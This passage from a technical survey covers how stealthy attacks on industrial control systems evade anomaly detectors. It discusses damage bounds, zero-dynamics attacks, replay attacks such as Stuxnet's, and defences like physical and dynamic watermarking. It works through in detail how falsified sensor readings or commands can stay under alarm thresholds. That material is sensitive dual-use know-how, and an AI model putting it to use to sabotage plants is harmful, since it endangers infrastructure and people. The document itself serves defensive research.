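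A long window allows a larger deviation in any single reading, a drawback that this comparison leaves out. In normal operation, 49 readings contribute about 147 to the sum, so the remaining reading can add another 32 before the window of 50 raises an alarm, while the single-reading test allows only 7.81.

The CUSUM settings are also somewhat idealised. The allowance of 3 equals the number of sensors, but Murguia and Ruths require it to be larger than that number. The threshold of 0.86 that Tunga and colleagues list for this allowance would cause a false alarm on more than one reading in five. A CUSUM with a true 5% false-alarm rate would need a higher threshold, but this would not change the long-run deviation.

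How the attacker divided the falsification among the sensors affected the damage more than the choice of detector did. The most harmful combination did 163% more damage than falsifying all three sensors equally, while replacing CUSUM with the single-reading test increased the damage by 61%.

### Hidden attacks and reachable sets

An operator could notice a zero-alarm attack because the usual false alarms stop, and could notice it sooner if false alarms are normally frequent. At a 5% false-alarm rate and one reading a second, the tank's detector averages three false alarms a minute, and the chance of two minutes without any is only 0.2%. If false alarms normally come once an hour, however, an operator would have to wait several hours before their absence suggested an attack.

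Murguia and Ruths show in their paper on reachable sets that a hidden attack can give the attacker much more freedom. An alarm records that the residual exceeded the threshold but not by how much. If the operator only counts alarms, the attacker can make the residuals that cause them as large as they like, so the reachable set has no limit. In the tank, for example, one reading in twenty could be wrong by a metre without changing the alarm rate.

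Murguia and Ruths suggest also monitoring the mean and variance of the residual. If both stay normal, at most 4% of readings can have a residual of five standard deviations or more. That is still far more than Gaussian noise would produce, but it means large errors can't be frequent.

Reachable sets are hard to compute exactly. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so in principle it can carry the plant anywhere, even without an attack. Murguia and Ruths therefore ignore noise and residuals above limits that are exceeded only with a chosen small probability. They then look for an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains every error the attacker can cause. An ellipsoid qualifies if any error inside it is still inside one step later, whatever the permitted noise and residual. They search numerically for the smallest ellipsoid that meets this condition. It may include errors that no attacker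 can cause, so the method can overestimate the danger.

The same calculation can help design the filter. A filter with a gain of zero ignores the sensors, so false readings have no effect on it, but it also can't correct its estimate. Murguia and Ruths therefore searched for the gain that gave the smallest ellipsoid while keeping the effect of noise on the residual below a set limit. In an example with one sensor and two state variables, this reduced the gain for the measured variable from 1.16 to 0.13. *Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (Murguia, van de Wouw and Ruths, 2017) applies the method to the state of the plant and also redesigns the controller.

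### Measuring damage on real equipment

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) studied stealthy attacks on working equipment. The earlier papers it reviewed had no consistent measure of success and no consistent assumption about the attacker. None had tested a detector in all three of simulation, a testbed and data from an operating plant.

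Urbina and colleagues first attacked one stage of their room-sized water-treatment testbed. This stage keeps the pH near 7 by starting an acid pump when the pH rises above 7.05 and stopping it when the pH falls below 6.95. A pH below 5 would damage membranes and pipes. In one attack, they made the sensor report a falsely high pH, so the pump kept running. In another, they kept the pump running despite commands to stop and made it report that it had stopped. With a false-alarm probability of 1%, CUSUM detected both attacks, while a test without memory detected only the attack on the sensor. But neither attack was designed to stay under the alarm threshold.

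Urbina and colleagues compare detectors by assuming that the attacker designs a new undetected attack for each alarm threshold. They plot the largest deviation per unit of time that such an attack can cause against the expected time between false alarms. The engineer chooses which quantity to measure, such as pH or water level. The better detector allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms. The ROC curve, the usual graph of a detector's performance, instead plots detection rate against false-alarm rate, using the same attacks at every threshold.

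The pH stage experiments ran ten undetected attacks averaging four minutes against a CUSUM detector with three different models. The estimated time for an attacker to bring the pH below 5 was more than five minutes with the most detailed nonlinear model, and less than three with a simpler nonlinear model or a linear one. Given enough time, the attacker succeeded against all three. At best, the settings compared also produced a false alarm about every two minutes, which would be hard for an operator to tolerate.

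The results for a water tank were better. The inlet is supposed to close when the level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so the attacker has to hide a difference of 0.3 m to cause an overflow. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes. The test without memory prevented overflow only with thresholds so low that false alarms were very frequent. CUSUM prevented it with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms, although this average comes from only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation. The tank's model was also much more accurate than the pH models, because it came from the conservation of mass rather than from fitting past data.

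Urbina and colleagues also recorded network traffic at a large water facility in the United States with more than 100 controllers. Since they couldn't attack a plant in use, they calculated what false values an attacker could have sent undetected. They modelled the 3.2% of signals that varied continuously, predicting each from its own past values. CUSUM again allowed less deviation than a test without memory. Using a second, closely correlated signal in the prediction reduced the deviation further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

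Attacks on actuators were simulated, because switching real pumps on and off fast enough to avoid detection would have damaged the pumps. The simulation covered frequency control in a power grid that normally runs at 60 Hz. When the detector's model included the controller's commands, an undetected attack could cause only about a tenth of the frequency deviation it could cause when the model left them out. The test without memory did better than CUSUM only when false alarms came at least once every 2.4 seconds.

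The attack's effect also depended on the controller. With a proportional controller, which responds only to the current error, the attacker could keep the frequency away from 60 Hz. A proportional-integral controller, which also responds to the accumulated error, brought the frequency back. The temporary deviation could still be large, and Urbina and colleagues note that a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators. The integral term did not provide this long-term protection when the attacker falsified sensor readings.

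False alarms can also do physical harm if the plant responds to them automatically. In the 2011 study, the controller responded to an alarm by ignoring the sensors and using the model to predict the effect of its commands. Cárdenas and colleagues therefore focused on ensuring that a false alarm could never drive the reactor into an unsafe state. Urbina and colleagues suggest extending their metric to measure the harm done by mistaken responses instead of counting false alarms.

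### Switching thresholds at random

An operator could also switch between a strict and a loose threshold at random. In *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation*, Anand, Hassan and Sandberg (2025) worked out when this reduces the expected damage. They assumed the attacker does as much damage as the current threshold allows, so the benefit doesn't depend on keeping the threshold secret.

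Whether switching at random between two thresholds limits damage better than a fixed threshold depends on the shape of the curve that Urbina and colleagues proposed, which plots damage against the time between false alarms. Random switching gives the average damage of the two thresholds, while a fixed threshold with the same average time between false alarms gives a point on the curve. If the curve flattens as it rises (is concave), that point lies above the average, so the fixed threshold allows more damage. If the curve gets steeper as it rises (is convex), the fixed threshold allows less.

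Suppose a chi-squared test with two sensors has two thresholds, one giving a false alarm every 20 readings on average and the other every 100. The largest constant residuals they allow are 2.45 and 3.03. Switching between the thresholds with equal probability allows an average of 2.74, whereas a fixed threshold with 60 readings between false alarms allows 2.86, so switching reduces the damage by about 4%.

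For the chi-squared test with an even number of sensors, Anand and colleagues derive an exact condition for concavity, and it held at every setting they checked. For an odd number, their theorem guarantees concavity only at thresholds so low that most healthy readings would cause an alarm. In their one-sensor example, the curve is convex when false alarms come less than about two readings apart, so a fixed threshold is better in that range, but no operator would choose such frequent false alarms. The example also plots the square of the deviation, and the deviation itself gives a concave curve even in that range.

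The conditions for CUSUM are more restrictive. The damage has to be a linear function of the threshold. Anand and colleagues prove this for an allowance that is a fixed fraction of the threshold, provided both are large enough compared with the noise. For a constant allowance, they checked linearity numerically in one example, with an attack lasting ten steps. In a long attack on a stable plant, a CUSUM's threshold has little effect on the damage, so switching the threshold should also have little effect. Anand and colleagues' extension to several sensors assumes that the noise is independent and equally strong in each.

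The way they count false alarms is also a problem. They average the times between false alarms, which gives 60 readings in the example. But if the operator picks a new threshold at each reading, as they propose, the false-alarm rates should be averaged instead. Rates of 5% and 1% average to 3%, or one false alarm in 33 readings. A fixed threshold with that rate allows a residual of 2.65, which is less than the 2.74 allowed by switching. With two sensors, a fixed threshold allows a smaller residual than switching at the same average false-alarm rate, for any two rates below 60%.

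### What the bounds assume

The theoretical bounds assume a worst-case attacker who has full knowledge and controls every sensor, so a real intruder would probably do less damage. Other assumptions favour the defender: the model is correct, and the plant is stable and linear with Gaussian noise. If real noise produces large residuals more often than Gaussian noise would, the operator has to raise the threshold to avoid extra false alarms, which lets larger attacks go undetected. In an unstable plant, the estimation error grows without limit even if the attacker only keeps real readings from reaching the filter.

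The bounds for the reactor also assume that the actuators carry out the controller's commands. Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls all the actuators and sensors can steer the plant into any state while keeping the residual at zero apart from noise, so no threshold helps detect the attack.

Finally, each bound applies to only one detector. A residual that stays at 1.96 standard deviations never sets off the chi-squared test. But healthy residuals scatter around zero, and the average of ten residuals of this size would be more than six standard errors away from it. An operator who also checked the average would catch the attack within seconds, so the attacker would have to do less damage to stay hidden. How much less depends on which other tests the operator runs, which a bound for a single detector doesn't account for.

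## A noisy linear plant watched by any possible detector: the proven trade-off

The damage limits for reactors and water tanks each apply to only one test. In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) proved a limit that holds whichever test the operator uses. It relates the damage an attacker does to how quickly the best possible detector could become sure of the attack.

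### What the theorem assumes

The plant is linear, as in the tank equations, and its noise is Gaussian with known covariances. A steady-state Kalman filter computes the residuals. The controller may use any rule to turn readings into commands.

The attacker can replace the commands with anything but can't alter the sensor readings. In the tank, this would mean taking over the valve and the pump while the level sensor keeps reporting correctly. This example assumes that the controller can set both to any flow, not just on or off. Bai and colleagues chose this case partly because most earlier work had studied falsified sensors. Their attacker knows the model, the noise covariances and the commands the controller meant to send. The attacker may also see the plant's true state, but can't predict the noise.

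The plant must also have no invariant zeros, which would let an attacker change the state without affecting the readings. The tank has none because its only state variable is the level, which a sensor measures.

Damage here means the error in the filter's predictions of what noise-free sensors would show. Bai and colleagues square this error, divide it by the residual's normal covariance Σ and average it over the long run. For the tank, the normal value is P/Σ = 2/4 = 0.5.

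### Strictly stealthy and ε-stealthy attacks

An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector is ever more likely to raise an alarm under attack than in normal operation. This requires the readings under attack to have exactly the same probability distribution as normal readings, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is zero.

Most attackers would accept less. Suppose a detector uses all k readings so far to decide whether an attack is under way, and may miss at most a fixed share of attacks. As k grows, a good detector can stay within that limit while its false-alarm probability keeps falling. Bai and colleagues call an attack ε-stealthy if, for every such detector, that probability shrinks no faster than e^(−εk) in the long run. With ε = 0.01, cutting the false-alarm probability tenfold takes at least 230 more readings, or nearly four minutes of tank readings. With ε = 1, two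 or three more readings can be enough.

This definition is based on the Chernoff–Stein lemma, a standard result about telling two probability distributions apart. According to the lemma, the fastest possible rate of decrease is the KL divergence of the attacked data from normal data, per reading.

To see why, suppose the detector computes how many times more probable the k observed readings are under the attack than in normal operation. If the divergence is D per reading, the logarithm of this ratio averages kD during an attack. If the readings are also ergodic, meaning that averages over time settle at their expected values, the logarithm is almost certainly close to kD when k is large. A threshold slightly below e^(kD) therefore catches nearly every attack. In normal operation the ratio averages 1, so the probability that it reaches e^(kD) is at most e^(−kD).

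No other test can do much better. Records typical of an attack are only about e^(kD) times rarer in normal operation than under attack, so a test that catches most of them must also raise false alarms with probability roughly e^(−kD).

The argument compares two distributions and holds for any test, even if the detector has unlimited memory and computing power and is designed for the specific attack. Real detectors are designed without that information and will usually be slower to detect the attack.

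Bai and colleagues show that an attack is ε-stealthy if its divergence is at most ε per reading and the readings are ergodic. Their damage bound relies on the converse, that every ε-stealthy attack has a divergence of at most ε per reading. But the published proof of the converse applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, and the converse can fail if the expected damage comes from enormous but increasingly rare errors. The bound does hold for every attack whose divergence is at most ε per reading, and in the rest of this section, ε-stealthy refers only to those attacks.

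### The bound and its numbers

Under an ε-stealthy attack, the weighted error is at most

normal value + N(δ(ε/N) − 1),

where N is the number of sensor outputs and the function δ satisfies

δ(x) = 2x + 1 + log δ(x).

The logarithm is natural, and δ is the solution that is at least 1. Because δ appears on both sides of the equation, it has to be computed numerically. With one sensor, δ(ε) is the largest factor by which the attacker can raise the mean squared residual. For the tank, the bound gives the following figures.

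| ε | δ(ε) | Largest root-mean-square error in the predicted level | Readings needed to cut the false-alarm probability tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 mm (normal) | no number is enough |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.69 mm | 230 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 2.26 mm | 23 |
| 1 | 4.51 | 4.00 mm | 2.3 |

At ε = 0.1, for example, the weighted error rises from 0.5 to at most 1.27. Multiplying by Σ = 4 mm² gives a mean squared error of at most 5.1 mm², or a root-mean-square error of 2.26 mm. Even at ε = 1, where the best detector would need only seconds, the error is less than three times its normal size.

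For small ε, the added damage is roughly 2√ε, so an attacker who accepts a tenth of that damage can hide for about a hundred times as long. For large ε, the added damage grows by about 2 for each unit of ε.

The total weighted error an attacker can add increases with the number of sensors. At ε = 0.1, the maximum is 0.77 with one sensor and 1.40 with four, although the amount per sensor falls to 0.35.

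In *Security in Stochastic Control Systems* (2015), Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta had already proved the bound for plants with one command and one sensor. If the sensor measures the state directly, as in the tank, the mean squared error is at most δP + (δ − 1)R. A less noisy sensor lowers both R and P, so the attacker has less noise to hide in. Even with a perfect sensor, disturbances inside the plant would still provide some cover.

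The bound is finite even for an unstable plant. In one example in the 2015 paper, any deviation doubles at every step if the controller does nothing. At ε = 1, the formula limits the mean squared error to about five times its normal value.

The damage measure limits the theorem's guarantee in two ways. It covers errors in predicted readings, so a quantity without its own sensor counts only as far as it affects the readings. It is also a long-run average, so a tank that overflows once during a two-minute attack would barely change it. For short attacks, an inequality from the proof is more useful because it applies to any number of readings. If the total divergence over 25 readings from one sensor is 0.5, the squared residual can average at most 31% above normal over those readings.

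### Why the bound holds

The proof uses residuals instead of readings because residuals are independent and Gaussian when there is no attack. The divergence is the same for both, since anyone who knows the filter and the intended commands can compute either from the other.

Bai and colleagues then split the divergence into two parts. The first measures how much information past residuals carry about the next one, which is zero in normal operation. The second measures how far each residual's own distribution departs from its distribution in normal operation. An attack can therefore become detectable by making residuals correlated over time or by changing their individual distributions.

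An attacker cannot do damage without making the residuals somewhat larger. For a given mean square, the increase that is hardest to detect leaves the residuals independent and Gaussian with mean zero, and enlarges them by the same factor at every moment and in every sensor. This follows from a standard result in information theory, that the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. If the variance grows by a factor δ, the divergence is ½(δ − 1 − log δ) for each reading of each sensor. Setting this equal to ε/N gives the equation for δ.

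A steady offset, like the one that evaded the chi-squared test on the tank, is much easier to detect. At ε = 0.01, the attacker can raise the mean squared residual by 21%. An offset that raised it by the same amount would have a divergence of 0.107 per reading, more than ten times ε.

The last step is to get from residuals to damage. The sensors are honest, so each residual is the error in the predicted reading plus sensor noise:

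r(k) = C(x(k) − x̂(k)) + v(k).

The two terms are independent because the attacker can't foresee the noise. The mean squared residual therefore equals the mean squared prediction error plus a fixed amount, so limiting one limits the other.

Bai and colleagues also prove that an attacker can reach the bound if the plant is right-invertible. A plant is right-invertible if suitable commands can produce any desired pattern of readings, which requires at least as many commands as sensors. To reach the bound, the attacker has to know the commands the controller intended, but also knowing the plant's state does not increase the possible damage. If the plant isn't right-invertible, the true limit may be lower. In an example with two commands and three sensors, the best attack that Bai and colleagues constructed fell somewhat short of the bound.

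### Why perfect stealth does no damage here

At ε = 0, δ is 1 and the added damage is zero, so a strictly stealthy attacker can't make the filter's predictions any worse. This follows from the equation for the residual, because strict stealth leaves the distribution of the residuals unchanged and the sensor noise is also unchanged, so the prediction error must stay the same size.

The theorem is consistent with the many published attacks that do great harm without changing the residuals at all, because those attacks rely on conditions that it rules out. In these attacks, either the plant can move in ways that the sensors don't register, or the sensor readings are false.

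### Zero dynamics: changes that no sensor registers

Suppose a pump moves water between two identical tanks, and the only sensor measures their combined volume. An attacker who controls the pump can empty one tank into the other without changing the combined volume, so no test on the readings can detect the attack, with or without noise.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out when undetectable attacks exist in linear plants without noise. An attack is undetectable if the plant could have produced the same readings without it, from some other starting state. This happens if and only if the attack excites only the plant's zero dynamics, the movements that leave every reading at zero.

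Such movements exist if and only if the plant has an invariant zero. For a plant whose commands alone are under attack, this is a number s for which some non-zero state x and some set of commands g satisfy

(sI − A)x = Bg and Cx = 0,

where I is the identity matrix. Commands that grow or shrink by a factor s at each step then move the state in the same proportion, while the sensors register nothing. If s is larger than 1 in size, the hidden movement grows without limit. If it is smaller than 1, the movement dies out. The two tanks are an extreme case in which every s satisfies the equations.

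Urbina and colleagues also made an exception for zero dynamics when they found that trustworthy sensors are enough to detect attacks on the rest of the plant. Pasqualetti and colleagues constructed several undetectable attacks on standard test models. One destabilised a three-generator power grid. In another, the attacker stole water from a reservoir in a municipal network, although this also involved falsifying measurements.

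Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that any attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable when noise is added. The theorem of Bai and colleagues rules out such attacks by assuming that the plant has no invariant zeros, so any false command to it would be detectable without noise. Noise makes partial concealment possible, and stealth becomes a matter of degree.

*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) still describes zero-dynamics attacks as perfectly stealthy against detectors that use output residuals. Adding a sensor can reveal such an attack even when changing the detection test would not. In the two-tank example, a level sensor in either tank would expose the attack.

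### False readings from an unstable plant

If the attacker falsifies the readings, the residual no longer contains the true prediction error, so residuals no longer track the damage. Bai and Gupta give a simple example in *On Kalman Filtering in the Presence of a Compromised Sensor* (2014). The plant has one sensor and no controller, its readings are distributed symmetrically around zero, and the attacker reverses the sign of each one. This also reverses the sign of each residual, but the residuals' distribution doesn't change because a Gaussian with mean zero is symmetric. The attack is therefore strictly stealthy, yet the filter's estimate puts the state on the wrong side of zero.

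The damage depends on whether the plant is stable. For the version of the tank in which a tenth of any deviation disappears each second, with readings measured as deviations from the normal level, Bai and Gupta's formula gives a root-mean-square error of 4.0 mm, compared with 1.3 mm in normal operation. If deviations don't die out by themselves, the error grows without limit. In the theorem about commands, by contrast, the damage at the same level of stealth was zero whether or not the plant was stable.

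Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, gave a necessary and sufficient condition under which an attacker who falsifies only some of the sensors can destabilise a plant without being caught by the failure detector. One of their proofs was wrong, but Mo has since published a sketch of a correct one, and the theorem still holds.

Jovanov and Pajic (2017), in *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the condition as follows. The estimation error can grow without limit if and only if

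- the matrix A has an eigenvalue of size 1 or more, so that some pattern of deviation, its eigenvector, doesn't die out by itself;
- at least one such pattern affects only sensors that the attacker controls; and
- the attacker can push the filter's error into that pattern.

The original tank meets the condition because its A is 1, which is why the gap between its true and estimated levels kept growing under a constant false residual.

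In an unstable plant, a small deviation grows on its own, and the filter's predictions account for this growth. An attacker can falsify the readings by adding a deviation that grows at the same rate. After a small initial disturbance, the readings match the predictions, just as the false power grid readings matched each other. The controller then corrects for a deviation that doesn't exist and drives the real plant away from its target. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) shows that, for a linear plant, the attacker needs to know only A and C, not the controller or the filter's gain.

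"Stealthy" has a weaker meaning here than in the theorem about commands. Jovanov and Pajic allow the attack to raise the probability of an alarm by at most a small ε at each reading, and they consider only detectors that add up scaled squared residuals. Their ε is a probability, while the ε used by Bai and colleagues is a divergence per reading. In *On the Performance Degradation of Cyber-Physical Systems under Stealthy Integrity Attacks*, Mo and Sinopoli (2016) computed the reachable set for an attacker who can falsify some sensors and also add commands. Their result also holds for only one test, the chi-squared detector.

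The condition also depends on how the operator estimates the state. Khazraei and Pajic, in *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020), replaced the Kalman filter with an estimator that takes a short batch of readings and looks for the smallest number of falsified sensors that would explain them. They assumed bounded noise instead of Gaussian noise. With this estimator, undetected errors can grow without limit even in a stable plant, because nothing compares one batch with the next. Also checking whether successive estimates fit the plant's dynamics detects some of these attacks, but unstable plants remain vulnerable.

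If false readings look exactly like real ones, no test on those readings can detect them, so the operator has to make some readings hard to forge. Jovanov and Pajic propose attaching a cryptographic code to some sensor messages. They prove that the estimation error stays bounded if the operator authenticates every sensor's readings for a few consecutive steps, at intervals that never exceed some limit. The tank needs only one authenticated reading each time. That reading reveals the error that has built up, so the attacker must keep the error small beforehand, even if the attacker knows the schedule. In three automotive case studies, authenticating less than 10% of messages kept control performance satisfactory.

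*Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) suggests a less demanding defence. The sensors multiply their readings by a secret matrix before sending them, and the control centre reverses the operation. If the matrix is well chosen, false data designed for the original readings produce a growing residual. The protection lasts only until the attacker estimates the matrix from intercepted data, so the operator has to change the matrix regularly.

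### Which parts need linearity and Gaussian noise

Part of the theorem relies only on information theory. For any kind of data, an attack is strictly stealthy if and only if it leaves the data's distribution unchanged. The Chernoff–Stein lemma requires known distributions and data whose long-run averages converge, but not a linear plant or Gaussian noise. This is why the KL divergence reappears in later work on camera-based control and decision processes.

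The step from residuals to damage also requires the sensors to report the true value plus noise that is independent of the prediction error. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. If someone falsifies the readings, this step fails even in a perfectly linear and Gaussian plant.

The function δ depends on linearity and Gaussian noise. Together they make the normal residuals independent and Gaussian, and a simple formula relates the mean square of such residuals to the divergence. If large residuals were more common in normal operation, the attacker could add occasional large errors while increasing the divergence much less, and δ would understate the damage. The proof that an attacker can reach the bound also uses linearity, because in a linear plant the effect of the false commands adds to the normal residual.

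All these results assume that the operator knows exactly what normal data look like. If the nominal model is uncertain, the detector must accept every distribution that might be normal, and the attacker needs to stay close to only one of them.

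## Replayed recordings: detecting an attack by adding a secret signal

Before each attack on the centrifuges, the Stuxnet worm recorded the plant's sensor values for 21 seconds. During the attack, it played the recording back to the control room in a loop (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016, *Dynamic Watermarking*).

In a replay attack, the attacker records the sensors while the plant runs normally, then sends harmful commands and plays the recording back. The attacker needs access to the sensors but no model of the plant. Sinopoli (2021), in *Toward AI-enhanced Design of Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, points out that once the replay begins, no information from the plant reaches the controller. The controller can then guarantee nothing about the plant, and the operator's only recourse is to detect the replay.

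### Why old readings pass the test

A program could look for the exactly repeated noise in a short loop, but a long recording need not repeat. The residual test can miss either, because the readings are genuine.

During a replay, the filter corrects its estimate with recorded readings, and the controller computes its commands from that estimate. The only other influence on the filter is the estimate it held when the replay began. If that influence fades, the filter's estimates and residuals come to match those from the recording. Those residuals were normal, so the alarm rate returns to the false-alarm rate.

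In 2009 Mo and Sinopoli worked out when this happens. Suppose the controller sets u = Fx̂, where x̂ is the estimate after the filter has corrected it with the latest reading, and K is the gain of that correction. At each step, the gap between the filter's current prediction and the one it made during the recording is multiplied by the matrix

M = (A + BF)(I − KC).

If every eigenvalue of M is smaller than 1 in size, the gap shrinks to zero and the chi-squared test is useless against a replay. If M is unstable, the gap grows, and *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) notes that the test statistic then soon exceeds any limit, so the detector catches every replay that lasts long enough.

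M describes how the filter and the controller behave when the readings don't respond to them. In the original water tank example, suppose the controller can set any flow and corrects half of the estimated deviation each second. Then A + BF and I − KC are both 0.5, and M is 0.25. If the filter's prediction is 8 mm away from the recorded one when the replay starts, the gap is 2 mm after one second and 0.5 mm after two. The detector might raise an alarm during that brief period, but after that it can't detect the replay.

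With one state variable and one sensor, M is stable whenever the control loop is, so such a plant is always vulnerable. In larger plants, M can be unstable even when the filter and the control loop are each stable.

### Adding a random signal to the commands

For plants with a stable M, Mo and Sinopoli proposed physical watermarking. At each step the controller draws a random number Δu with mean zero, adds it to the normal command, and sends the sum to the actuator. It also sends the sum to the filter, so that the next prediction includes the expected effect of Δu. The detector then tests the residual as before.

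Live readings contain the plant's response to Δu. The prediction contains it too, so the two cancel and the false-alarm rate doesn't change. A recording contains the response to an old watermark. The mismatch between the old watermark and the current one enlarges the residual, and the mismatch persists because the controller keeps drawing new numbers. Sinopoli describes this as a challenge and a response, where the challenge depends on a secret and a poor response reveals the attacker.

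For a watermark with covariance G, the average of the chi-squared statistic z rises during a replay from m, the number of sensors, to

m + 2 tr(CᵀΣ⁻¹CV), where V = MVMᵀ + BGBᵀ.

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and V is the variance that one watermark adds to the filter's predictions. The factor of 2 appears because both the old watermark and the current one contribute.

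### What the watermark costs

The watermark disturbs the plant all the time, even when there is no attack. Engineers usually measure the resulting loss of performance as the increase in a weighted average of squared deviations and squared commands, which is what the standard linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller minimises. The effect on the tank's level is easier to picture. The table uses the controller described above and a chi-squared threshold of 3.84.

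| Standard deviation of the watermark | Normal fluctuation of the level (standard deviation) | Readings that raise an alarm during a replay |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 1.5 mm | 5% |
| 1 mm | 1.9 mm | 11% |
| 2 mm | 2.8 mm | 27% |

A watermark with a standard deviation of 1 mm, the same as that of the tank's own disturbances, roughly doubles the alarm rate. To raise the rate from 5% to 27%, the operator has to let the level fluctuate almost twice as much as before.

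In *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014) looked for the watermark that most improves detection for a given loss of control performance. The detection rate has no convenient formula, so in Sinopoli's account the designer maximises the rise in the average test statistic instead. Both this rise and the LQG cost are proportional to the watermark's covariance, so the designer can first decide which combination of commands to disturb, and then how strongly. In one of Sinopoli's examples, choosing the combination well increased the relative rise in the statistic by roughly a factor of ten. He also reports that when false alarms have to be rare, a watermark whose successive values are correlated does considerably better than one whose values are independent.

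The main drawback of a weak watermark is slower detection. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) plots the average detection delay against the added LQG cost for a model of four connected water tanks with two commands. The delay rises sharply once the added cost falls below about 0.8, which corresponds to a watermark variance of 0.29 in each command.

These calculations rely on covariances and a linear plant. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) analyzes the same trade-off for nonlinear plants by bounding how far two different inputs can drive the outputs apart. Its conditions are sufficient for a given level of detection and a given loss of performance, so a watermark that fails them may still work.

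### Attackers who can read the commands

A replay attacker who only records sensor readings never learns the watermark. But the controller has to send its commands to the actuators, often over the same network as the readings, and an attacker may be reading those commands too.

*Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, 2016) compares two attackers. One reads and falsifies the sensor messages without trying to understand the plant. The other also intercepts the commands and uses them with the readings to learn how the plant responds. The paper proves that an attacker who knows the watermark exactly can carry out a replay that the chi-squared detector can't distinguish from normal operation.

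They then simulated both attackers on a simplified model of a chemical process with four commands and four sensors, and measured the share of the attack time during which the detector raised an alarm. Over 500 runs, the median share was above 0.9 for the attacker who ignored the plant's behaviour and about 0.2 for the one who learned it.

The watermark in these runs was stationary, meaning its statistical properties never changed. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues proposed switching between several kinds of random signal, with different averages and variances, to make the attacker's learning harder. Using three kinds improved the detection ratio against the learning attacker, and the improvement was larger when the controller switched every 7 time steps than every 20.

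I would be wrong to read this as a full repair.

The switching signal hampers an attacker who is still learning, but Sinopoli notes that an attacker who already knows the model and can see the commands can simulate the plant's response to them, including the effect of the watermark. The defender therefore has to keep the whole command secret, not only the random part. Rubio-Hernán and colleagues report no control cost for the switching watermark, although two of its three signals have a non-zero average and would push the plant off its target.

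Keeping the watermark secret doesn't help against an attacker who knows the model and can both add commands and alter readings. The attacker subtracts only the effect of the added commands from the real readings, which leaves the genuine response to the watermark in place. Control engineers call this a covert attack. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that tests which only observe can fail against attackers who know this much, and that defenders should use whatever freedom they have in running the plant. One such defence, which Sinopoli calls a moving target, changes the plant's dynamics at random, so the attacker's model goes out of date before it is accurate enough to use.

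### Dynamic watermarking: a guarantee against any false readings

Satchidanandan and Kumar asked how much an attacker could achieve against a watermark by sending false readings of any kind, not just replayed ones. Their attacker controls the sensors and knows the model and the control rule.

Without a watermark, this attacker can ignore the real plant and run a simulated one, adding random noise of the right size. The controller computes its commands from the readings it receives, so the attacker can work out the commands as well. No test on the readings can then detect the attack.

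Suppose now that the actuator adds a random signal e(k), which it discloses to nobody. In the simplest case, with one state variable that an honest sensor measures exactly, the plant follows

x(k+1) = ax(k) + bg(k) + be(k) + w(k),

where g(k) is the command that the control rule prescribes. From the reported readings y, the actuator computes the change that the model and the prescribed command don't explain:

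d(k) = y(k+1) − ay(k) − bg(k).

If the sensor is honest, d(k) equals be(k) + w(k). The actuator checks two long-run averages:

- the average of (d − be)² should equal the variance of w;
- the average of d² should equal the variance of w plus b² times the variance of e.

Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that if the readings pass both tests, the square of whatever the sensor added to d averages zero in the long run.

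To see why, call the added part *v*. The first test requires *v* + *w* to be no larger on average than the plant's noise *w* alone, so unless *v* is negligible, it must partly cancel that noise. The two tests together also require *v* to be uncorrelated with the watermark. But the sensor observes only *be* + *w*, the sum of the watermark's effect and the noise, and can't separate them. If *v* cancels some of the noise, it also cancels some of the watermark, and the resulting correlation reveals the attack.

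In a stable plant, the average squared difference between the reported and the true state is therefore zero, and the plant performs as well as the readings indicate, apart from the fluctuation caused by the watermark. The guarantee is weaker in the original tank, where nothing brings the level back, because errors that shrink over time can have an average square of zero and still add up to a large deviation.

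This complements the theorem of Bai and colleagues, in which the sensors report correctly and the attacker replaces the commands. Here the actuators must carry out their commands correctly, but every sensor may report false readings. The communication network must also be secure, so that nobody can alter messages or read the secret signal. Cryptography can protect a message between the sensor and the controller, but it can't ensure that the sensor's reading is true, which is the problem the watermark addresses.

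The proof also requires an exact linear model. For a system with several state variables that the sensors measure directly, it requires at least as many independent commands as state variables. Satchidanandan and Kumar extend the result to noise that isn't Gaussian, but only for a watermark with the same distribution and strength as the noise, which raises the standard deviation of the total disturbance by about 41%. With Gaussian noise, the watermark can be as weak as the operator likes, but a weaker watermark makes detection slower.

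The largest gap between the theorem and practice is that the guarantee, like the bound of Bai and colleagues, covers only a long-run average, while a real attacker may behave honestly for months before attacking. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore suggest repeating the tests over short windows. In their simulation of a stable plant, with a watermark as strong as the noise, the statistic stayed within its normal range until the attack began at step 4,500, then climbed steadily. They don't prove how much damage an attacker could do within a window, which is what an operator would most want to know.

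### A robot arm that weakens its own commands

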